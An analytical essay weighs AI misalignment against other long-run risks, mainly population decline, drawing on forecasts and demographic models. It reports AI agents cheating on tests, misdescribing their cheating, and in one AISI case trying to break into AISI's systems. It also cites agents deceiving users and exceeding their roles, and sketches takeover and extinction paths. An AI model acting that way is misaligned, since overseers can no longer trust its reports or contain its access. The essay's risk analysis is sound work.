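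Developers assess their own models too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that their safety frameworks generally test for dangerous capabilities, and that the industry's areas of consensus are weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. A model can have a dangerous capability without tending to use it, so a rating based on capability is not an estimate of misalignment. Gray Swan (2026) reports that much of the developers' test data remains private. Outsiders therefore have to rely partly on trust when a company with a commercial interest in a low rating gives its own model one.

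### What cheating shows about catastrophe

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the claim that small-scale cheating is a warning about situations where more is at stake. The claim has some merit, because the tests show that training can produce behaviour its designers did not intend, in systems that understand what people want. Such behaviour was mainly a theoretical prediction ten years ago and is now observed routinely.

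An agent that cheats to pass a test may have no aim that outlasts the test. The argument for catastrophe depends on a system that pursues an unwanted goal over a long period and across many situations, and takes resources from people to do so. Cheating rates do not measure whether a system would do this. A far more capable model that cheats 1 per cent of the time, and only when it would succeed, could be more dangerous than a clumsy, blatant model that cheats 60 per cent of the time and is easy to switch off.

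The closest thing to power-seeking in these tests happened after AISI misconfigured one of its hacking exercises, making it impossible to solve. The agent kept trying to cheat, and it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to break into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Nobody had given the agent a goal of acquiring access, and it seems to have sought access only because that would help it finish the exercise. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, and it shows that an AI can make an unwanted grab for resources without having an ambitious goal.

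METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both used deception and exceeded its permitted role. METR collected cases that people had noticed and written up, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents occur. In none of the cases did an agent try to take control of anything larger than a computer system.

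Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence too. A system that planned to seize control only when it could win would behave well until then. Critics may complain that this makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, because researchers can count bad behaviour as support for it and discount good behaviour. The complaint is fair if researchers look only at behaviour. They could answer it with reliable ways to inspect a system's goals directly, but they do not yet have any.

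### Would the safeguards hold?

Oversight has worked fairly well so far. To the best of its knowledge, AISI has caught every attempt to cheat that could have affected its published results, by having people read the transcripts with help from another AI model that looks for suspicious actions. Simpler methods did badly. When AISI asked models what they had done, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI expects oversight to get harder as models become more capable.

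Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could work in the long run. Every safeguard has a weak point, such as a tired human reviewer or an off switch that might fail, and small risks accumulate. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would be about 7 per cent over 75 years and 63 per cent over 1,000.

That calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If better techniques reduced it by 5 per cent every year, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent however long humanity lasted. Much therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than AI becomes more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to get ahead at times and fall behind at others, and they think a few bad periods could be enough for disaster. They also suspect that developers with a perfectly safe system would use the margin of safety to build a more powerful one.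 That prediction is plausible and resembles what AI companies do now, but rules or public pressure could change how companies and governments behave.

### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

The five steps fit a sudden takeover most easily. In a sudden takeover, a misaligned system, or several acting together, gains a decisive advantage over people, possibly after a period of deception. Chin treats a gradual loss of control as a separate risk.

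Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how AI could do lasting harm gradually in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because these systems need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most of them have it because they do useful work.

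If AI systems did that work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose to firms that did not. Workers would no longer receive most of the income, and the economy would respond less to what they wanted. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. It might also be much better able to influence what they thought, making it harder for them to organise.

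Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through investments or state payments, but have little say in how the world develops. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could end in extinction.

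People could lose control through gradual disempowerment even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems will not be enough. They use "misalignment" to describe whole societies that stop serving human interests. If the word covers only the aims of AI systems, much of gradual disempowerment belongs in a separate entry, because including all of it would overstate the risk from misalignment.

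Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios hardly resist. The accounts he criticises contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as customers who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could produce strikes, new political movements and bans long before machines replaced most workers.

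Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say voters might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. They explain how resistance could fail, but not why it would. People would have the most power to resist early on, while the economy still needed their work, and Jedlička gives good reasons to think many would use it. His argument makes a smooth loss of human power seem less likely, but he expects serious social conflict instead.

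### Could AI kill everyone?

An objection would remove misalignment from a list of existential risks if it showed that one of the five steps almost certainly fails. If it showed only that a step is less likely, misalignment would rank lower but stay on the list.

RAND gave no probability for AI in its assessment for the American government, but later studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

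- **Nuclear weapons:** Firing all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.
- **Disease:** A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, when a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.
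- **Climate:** Ordinary global warming would leave somewhere habitable, even if only near the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would not. That is less than the weight of plastic that people make in a year, but an AI would have to get the gases manufactured without inspectors noticing.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its plans, and kept running after society had collapsed. The team also concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. But it thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

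The study therefore does not confirm the hypothesis it tested. It does give good reason to think that extinction is much harder to bring about than people often assume, which should lower estimates of its probability. Even if Vermeer had shown extinction to be impossible, misalignment would still belong on a list of risks to civilisation, because humanity could survive but permanently lose control.

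Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI which had already taken control would not need to hurry. It could set some people against others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. The Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, calls killing everyone at that stage trivial, but offers little support for so strong a claim. It is right, though, that RAND's hardest problem, hunting down scattered survivors, gets much easier with unlimited time and no organised opposition. The more important question is then whether an AI could take control in the first place, which cannot be settled by counting warheads.

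### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in charge. They reject the view that AI is a new kind of agent that might replace humanity. They expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea.

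They also think alignment is the wrong main defence. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, quotes them comparing alignment to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". They say alignment assumes that AI systems will act alone in high-stakes situations, which is not how people use safety-critical technology. They prefer to treat AI safety like cybersecurity, where engineers keep finding and fixing particular weaknesses without expecting a final solution.

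Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. They argue that a system that took its orders too literally, or lacked common sense, would fail earlier and easier tests, so nobody would give it serious power. This is a good answer to the story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips because somebody asked it for paperclips. It is less convincing against the behaviour METR found. Those models had enough common sense to know what users wanted and cheated anyway, so a system like them might pass the earlier tests.

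AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that AI will spread slowly, that people can control powerful systems without aligning them, and that they can safely give a risk low priority because it is speculative. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI the same kind of thing as earlier inventions.

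This is the strongest of the main objections to including misalignment in the ranking. If nobody ever gave AI systems independent power over anything vital, a misaligned system could do only limited damage. But this restraint would have to hold everywhere, including in armies at war and in companies losing to less careful rivals. It is plausible that airlines and hospitals would show such restraint for the next ten or twenty years, but harder to believe that every government and company would for the rest of the century. The argument could justify leaving misalignment out of a ranking with a ten-year horizon, but over 75 years it only lowers the probability of lasting harm.

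### Are viruses the greater worry?

Some scientists accept that AI could be dangerous but worry more about other things. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that there was "no contest" between an AI that escapes from a laboratory and kills millions and a virus that does the same. He saw the virus as the real worry and thought such an AI was still very far away.

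Etzioni is probably right that a pandemic is more likely than AI to kill millions of people in the next few years. Pandemics have done so many times, and no AI system has, so disease should rank above misalignment among global catastrophic risks in the short term.

The comparison between a virus and misaligned AI changes for extinction, because RAND's main difficulty with disease was that some people would isolate themselves and survive. A hostile AI system could search for those survivors, which a virus cannot do, so a pandemic would be more likely to end the species if such a system were directing it than if the virus had escaped. The virus is still the more likely cause of a catastrophe, but misaligned AI may be the more likely cause of extinction, as in Ord's table.

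Broad and Metz also quote people who distrust the whole discussion. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, says that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, complains that people still frame the debate as they did before modern AI existed. Both criticisms are reasons to suspect that worried experts overestimate the danger and to give their probabilities less weight, but neither shows that any of the five steps fails. The people who predicted early on that trained systems would pursue unintended goals may have been attached to their theory, but researchers have since observed this behaviour in models from several companies.

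## How likely do forecasters think an AI catastrophe is?

The Lancet Commission cites two estimates from 2022 of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts put it at 3 per cent and superforecasters at 0.4 per cent. Both figures are judgements that depend a good deal on whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

### Estimating something that has never happened

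The simplest method is a survey. Researchers ask many people the same question and report the median, which has half the answers above it and half below. A survey can reach thousands of people cheaply, but respondents may spend only a minute on the question and lose nothing if they are wrong.

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, which works for questions about next year's inflation but not for questions about 2100, because forecasters would have to wait too long for a prize. Organisers can instead reward forecasters for predicting what other well-informed people will say, or for writing arguments that improve other people's forecasts. These rewards encourage effort, but a forecaster who thinks everyone else is wrong may earn a larger reward by agreeing with them.

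In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group, and the extra rounds clear up disagreements that arose only because people read the question differently.

Analysts can also break the event into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply, as Cappelen and colleagues do with their four survival stories. This helps to show where people disagree, but small differences compound. If one person gives each story a 50 per cent chance of success and another gives each 70 per cent, their estimates of the chance of destruction are 6.25 and about 0.8 per cent. That nearly eightfold difference is about the size of the gap between the experts and the forecasters in 2022.

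### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those two groups took part in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on the questions for four months. They forecast first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

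The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives median forecasts from the tournament, whose results the institute published in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts in each row specialise in that danger.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
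|---|---|---|
| AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity | 4% | 8% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. So even the more sceptical group agreed with Ord that AI is a greater existential risk than nuclear war, though their probabilities were far lower than his. The AI questions did not separate misalignment from misuse, so the figures for misalignment alone should be somewhat lower.

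Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, explains that the organisers had hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce agreed figures. Both groups had prizes to win and months to persuade each other, but in most categories of risk their estimates remained far apart.

The institute then held a smaller and more intensive debate, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025). Twenty-two people who disagreed strongly about AI spent eight weeks working through their differences. At the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, while the median worried participant put it at 20 per cent. The two sides were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next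 thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of this at 30 per cent and the worried participants at 40 per cent.

This suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. A sceptic who thinks dangerous AI is centuries away and a worried participant who expects it within decades will give very different estimates of the risk by 2100, even if they have similar views of what happens once it arrives. If so, evidence about the speed of AI progress should bring their estimates closer together, and some of that evidence is now available.

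### How the forecasters did on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Four of the resolved questions were about AI's progress on difficult tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to each result.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
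|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The rest of the results give little support to the idea that the experts were also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The median expert thought that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster said 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts tend to expect any technology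 to advance quickly, and were closer on AI because it did.

The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

Faster progress matters most for the first of the five steps to an AI catastrophe, in which systems become more capable than people at most tasks. It is weaker evidence about whether those systems will have unwanted aims, although it leaves less time to build safeguards. A superforecaster who gave 0.4 per cent in 2022 because powerful AI seemed far off now has a good reason to raise the figure, but one who expected people to notice a dangerous system and switch it off has much less reason to.

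### The 2026 Delphi study

The tournament treated AI as a single danger, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) divided it into 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to compare these risks over three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one.

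For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by late 2030. The experts did this for two scenarios, "business as usual", in which nobody takes any new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations take cost-effective ones.

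Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. These thresholds are much lower than others in use. Bostrom and Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses as the threshold for a global catastrophe, and the tournament required roughly 800 million deaths.

Under this definition, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the highest of the 24. A wave of cyberattacks that cost companies 100 billion dollars, as much as a single bad hurricane can cost, would qualify as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless began with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions".

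The definition explains most of the difference between these figures and the tournament's. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasters, who were considering a catastrophe that killed around 800 million people, gave probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030. The two sets of numbers may be consistent, because a loss of 100 billion dollars is much more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity.

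### Where misalignment stands among the 24

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that could do mass harm through skills such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether the cause is a malicious user, a misaligned system or a malfunction, so it is not the same as misalignment. The entry closest to misalignment in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

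The experts gave misalignment about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. That is lower than their figures for dangerous capabilities and for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (21 per cent), and close to those for concentration of power (18 per cent) and competition between developers (16.6 per cent). Misalignment therefore ranks near the top by probability of catastrophe. By average severity, which also counts smaller harms, it falls outside the top five, while false information is among them. This seems reasonable over five years, since false information does some harm every day while misalignment might do very little or a great deal.

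All 272 experts also chose the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, ahead of the concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities. Misalignment was again outside the top five.

The experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from misalignment from about 17 to 9 per cent. If they are right, fairly cheap measures could prevent nearly half of this risk, which makes its amenable loss large. Five other risks, including unemployment and environmental harm, stayed above 10 per cent even with mitigations. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and they deliberately left the measures vague, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another an international treaty.

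The experts disagreed more about misalignment than about risks that have already occurred, such as cybercrime. In their comments, some argued that current AI systems have no goals of their own and only reflect human values. Others thought cheap measures would help only a little because no existing theory explained how goals arise in these systems.

### Why the Delphi percentages look high

Forecasters gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even after governments act to mitigate them. That is surprisingly high for risks such as toxic content and systems that work better for some groups of people than for others, although these can do real damage.

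The answer format may be partly responsible. People who divide 100 points among five boxes tend to leave a few in each, and someone with no idea might put 20 in every box. The highest figure in the study, 21.5 per cent, is barely above that. The format should affect all 24 risks similarly, so their order is probably more reliable than the percentages.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures for separate risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. If a misaligned system designed a virus, the same disaster could count under misalignment, dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Treating those 18 as independent, at exactly 10 per cent each, would give an 85 per cent chance of at least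 one catastrophe by 2030, but that figure ignores the overlap.

### What AI researchers think

The experts in the Delphi study specialise in AI's risks. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed a broader group in late 2023, made up of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Most of them work on making AI more capable. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

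Some respondents saw a version of the question that asked about the same outcome but specified that it would result from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the median for the original question. The two medians can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be likelier than all of them together. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The second version is closer to misalignment, so an analyst who took both medians at face value would rate misalignment a greater risk than AI as a whole.

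A change of a few words doubled the answer, so the gap between a survey that reports 5 per cent and another that reports 10 may come only from the wording. Still, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. This counts against the common dismissal that only a small group of campaigners takes extinction seriously.

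### Who gets asked

People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about them. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the study. Others nominated themselves on a public form. Each expert rated the risks in their own field, and people often consider their own field's risks more important than outsiders do. About four-fifths of the experts were from Europe or North America.

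Employees of AI companies might have the opposite bias, since their income depends on AI, but only nine of the Delphi experts worked for a leading developer.

Superforecasters have no professional stake in AI risk, but they may be biased too, because they earned the title on short-range questions, where expecting little change is usually right. In the 2022 tournament, the individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. That experience may have taught them to give low probabilities to anything dramatic. The habit works well for most questions, but it would be a serious mistake if it led them to underestimate the chance of a rare catastrophe.

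### Fear of the unfamiliar

Decades of psychological research support Hammitt's warning that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. Paul Slovic, who did much of the research, found that people rate a danger as worse when it seems new, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. In one set of surveys, members of an American civic group and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while specialists in risk ranked it 20th.

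Misaligned AI has all the features that Slovic found make people dread a risk, so some of the concern about it probably comes from dread. But these features had much less effect on the specialists in his surveys, apparently because they relied on statistics about deaths. AI experts have no such statistics and may rely on the same feelings as everyone else.

It is hard to say how much to correct for this, because the features that cause dread are partly good reasons for concern. People should worry more about an uncontrollable, worldwide disaster than about an equally likely one that they could contain.

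### No track record at long range

Nobody has shown that they can forecast rare disasters eighty years ahead. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, so the institute can then test forecasts made eight years in advance, but extinction forecasts for 2100 will remain untested for most of this century. The median forecast in the tournament was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But taking the median removes only the errors that differ between people, and everybody could be wrong in the same direction, as they were about the mathematics olympiad.

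Forecasts of births and debt are much easier to check than forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Demographers can compare old projections with later birth counts. Most of the women who will have children in the next twenty years have already been born, though the United Nations' recent projections have been too high. Economists can test their warnings against centuries of defaults, though they are better at identifying a vulnerable government than at predicting when lenders will refuse it.

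### What the spread does to a ranking

The earlier example of three invented risks shows how much this uncertainty matters. Risk A, the small chance of losing everything for good, had a probability of 2 per cent. The table shows the losses, in years of human welfare, if that probability is instead 0.4 or 12 per cent and risks B (the certain, slow loss) and C (the likely, brief one) stay the same. The higher probability is 30 times the lower, a smaller gap than in the debate Rosenberg and colleagues ran, where the two sides' final estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

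| Horizon | A at 0.4% | A at 12% | B | C | A's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.067 | 0.125 | Third, or second |
| 75 years | 0.15 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 | Third, or first |
| 1,000 years | 3.85 | 115.5 | 13.75 | 0.25 | Second, or first |

A ranking over 75 years should give AI misalignment a range of places, from first to last, because no forecaster has earned enough trust to settle on one. Its place is more certain over longer periods. Over 1,000 years, a permanent loss of everything is so large that even a 0.4 per cent chance of it outranks a brief crisis.

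A risk can belong on the list without ranking high. A 0.4 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people now alive is an expected loss of about 33 million lives, more than twice the excess deaths from COVID-19 in its first two years. That chance is also nearly 500 times the chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid striking the Earth in a century, a danger that governments pay astronomers to watch for. The expected loss includes only people now alive, so this argument doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

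On the rough assumptions used earlier, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 per cent is just high enough for AI to pass the Lancet Commission's test of a billion DALYs. The lowest estimate, 0.12 per cent from the sceptics in the later debate, falls short, although it still amounts to almost 10 million expected deaths.

A sceptic could reasonably leave AI off a list of major causes of death over five years. The earlier forecasters' range for 2030 starts at 0.01 per cent. At that probability, an event that killed 800 million people would have an expected toll of 80,000, fewer than die in car crashes in a month.

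## How much lasting harm could population decline do?

Population projections have sometimes been very accurate a few decades ahead. Spears and Geruso note that the United Nations' 1990 projection of 8.5 billion people for 2025 was only 3.6 per cent off. Its 1968 projection for 2000 was off by 4.6 per cent. But lasting harm from population decline would build up over centuries, and nobody has a track record of predicting how many children people will want that far ahead.

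### When the population will peak

The United Nations' main projection has the world's population peaking at 10.3 billion in the 2080s and falling only slightly, to 10.2 billion, by 2100, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Spears and Geruso cite two projections with an earlier peak, one in the 2070s from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, and one in the 2060s from IHME, Murray's institute. Both have women averaging about 1.67 children by 2100, compared with 1.86 in the United Nations' projection at the time.

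Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a still lower peak of about nine billion around 2056, which is close to the United Nations' low-birth-rate scenario. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) gives that scenario's peak as 8.9 billion in 2053, followed by a fall to 7.0 billion by 2100. China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, between the 6.2 the United Nations had expected and the 4.7 in its low scenario.

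Some of the disagreement is about current population data. Engelman (2026) points out in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics* that only about a quarter of countries have held a census since the COVID-19 pandemic began. India's last census was in 2011 and Nigeria's was in 2006. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect official figures overstate births in some African countries. If they do, the world's population could peak earlier than the United Nations expects.

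A thirty-year difference in the date of the population peak matters a great deal to a pension fund or an energy company. It matters less for the long run, because all of these groups expect the world's fertility rate to be below two by the end of the century, and the size of the eventual decline depends mostly on how long the rate stays below two.

### Ten generations at 1.5 children

At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 71 per cent of the size of the one before. After n generations:

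population = starting population × (1.5 ÷ 2.1)ⁿ

Starting from 10 billion people, the formula gives a population of about 350 million after ten generations, or about 300 years. That is roughly the world's population in the fourteenth century.

The table repeats the calculation for other fertility rates. The last column comes from a more detailed model by Spears and Geruso, which follows the United Nations' projection until 2100 and then moves every country to the rate shown.

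| Children per woman | Place with roughly this rate in 2023 | Each generation compared with the last | 10 billion people after ten generations | Year when births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 86% | 2.1 billion | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 79% | 950 million | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 71% | 350 million | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 57% | 37 million | 2280 |
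| 1.0 | South Korea | 48% | 6 million | 2270 |

Spears and Geruso use 10 million births a year as an arbitrary marker for the point at which a complex economy might become hard to sustain. Births were last that low around 800 BCE, and about 140 million babies were born in 2022. They also calculate that if the whole world had the American fertility rate, there would be fewer than 30 billion future births. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so about four-fifths of everyone who will ever live would already have been born.

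All of these rates are plausible. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, will settle around 1.2 in Latin America and might hold near 1.5 in northern Europe. They think probably only very religious societies will sustain even 1.8.

The calculation makes several assumptions, some of which hardly matter. If replacement took only 2.05 children, as it does where few children die, ten generations would leave 440 million people instead of 350 million. The important assumption is that the average stays at 1.5 children for three centuries, however much work, religion, medicine and the family change in that time. The calculation also treats humanity as a single group with one birth rate.

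Extinction would take much longer than ten generations. At 1.5 children per woman, the population would take about 43 generations, or 1,300 years, to fall below 5,000, the extinction threshold used in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) assumes a long-run rate of about 1.35 and gets a similar result, with 10 million people in 2500 and fewer than 10,000 by 3000. Swanson and Tayman get a much earlier date, 2394, because they assume fertility never stops falling. Even if nobody had another child after 2024, the population in their model would not reach zero until 2134.

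Spears and Geruso call it "silly" to extend their projection of population decline indefinitely. They use it only to show that humanity could quickly become small enough to be vulnerable.

### How small is dangerously small?

The hypothetical disease in RAND's extinction study, which kills 99.99 per cent of people, offers a rough test of that vulnerability. If the population had already fallen to 350 million, the disease would leave 35,000 survivors, more than the few thousand who might be enough to revive the species. If the population had fallen to 10 million, only 1,000 would survive, and they might never find one another.

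By this test, ten generations at 1.5 children per woman would make humanity more vulnerable without bringing it close to extinction. The danger becomes serious at tens of millions of people or fewer, and the population would take another century or two to fall that far at the same rate. The test leaves out that a small society would also be less able to defend itself, because it would have fewer people to develop a vaccine or run the factories that make it.

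Small societies can also lose what they know. *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, mentions two cases from earlier research by the economist Michael Kremer. Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years, and the small population of nearby Flinders Island eventually died out. Kremer thought these cases had limited importance for the world as a whole. A world of a few hundred million people would still be far larger than these island societies of a few thousand, and it would have libraries and computers to preserve its knowledge.

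### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The main economic argument for worrying about a shrinking population is that fewer people will produce fewer ideas, which can benefit everyone. Once somebody has invented a vaccine, for example, everyone can use the recipe, whereas a meal feeds only one person.

Jones builds this into a model. In the simplest version, income per person depends on the stock of knowledge, and the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If the population halves, knowledge grows half as fast.

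Suppose that knowledge grows at 2 per cent a year today and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. After about 70 years the population has halved and knowledge grows at only 1 per cent. After 140 years it grows at half a per cent. The gains keep getting smaller, and all of them together, out to infinity, add up to a limited amount:

final knowledge ÷ today's knowledge = e^(g ÷ η) = e^(2% ÷ 1%) = e² ≈ 7.4

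Here g is today's growth rate of knowledge, η is the rate at which the population shrinks, and e is the constant used to describe continuous growth, about 2.718. In Jones's 2020 draft, knowledge rises to 7.4 times its present level and then stalls. The published version uses 1 per cent for both rates, and knowledge rises to only 2.7 times its present level.

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. In the model, the people who remain are much richer than people are now, and population decline does its harm by preventing later progress.

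The simple version assumes that new ideas are as easy to find as old ones were. Studies of several industries suggest that they get harder to find, so the same number of researchers produces less and less growth. When Jones allows for this, final income per person in the example is only 1.9 times today's instead of 7.4. Judging how much harm population decline does requires comparing this result with what would happen if the population held steady. The next table compares the two cases using the same equations and gives income per person after 300 years as a multiple of today's.

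| | Steady population | Population shrinking 1% a year | Loss from shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas stay equally easy to find | 403 times | 6.7 times | 98% |
| Ideas get harder to find | 2.7 times | 1.9 times | 29% |

If ideas get harder to find, growth slows sharply even with a steady population, so depopulation has less progress to prevent. The loss still keeps growing, reaching about half of income after 1,000 years. But a 29 per cent loss would rank very differently from a 98 per cent loss beside other risks, and the evidence on research supports the smaller estimate.

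The economist Robin Hanson goes further. He expects innovation to stop as the world economy shrinks, and not to resume for a long time, until some growing population restarts it. The simple model supports much of this, since after 300 years knowledge would be growing at 0.1 per cent a year instead of 2, too slowly for most people to notice in a lifetime. This might not be a disaster, because a society that stopped inventing could still keep its hospitals if it had enough people who knew how to run them. But Jones adds that living standards would fall if knowledge decayed at a steady rate.

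Spears and Geruso give further reasons to think that a larger population is richer per person. In a big economy, people can specialise enough for a surgeon to spend a career on one kind of heart surgery. A big market also spreads fixed costs over more customers. A new drug costs as much to develop for a million patients as for a billion, so companies may never develop drugs for rare diseases, which would include every disease if the population were small enough.

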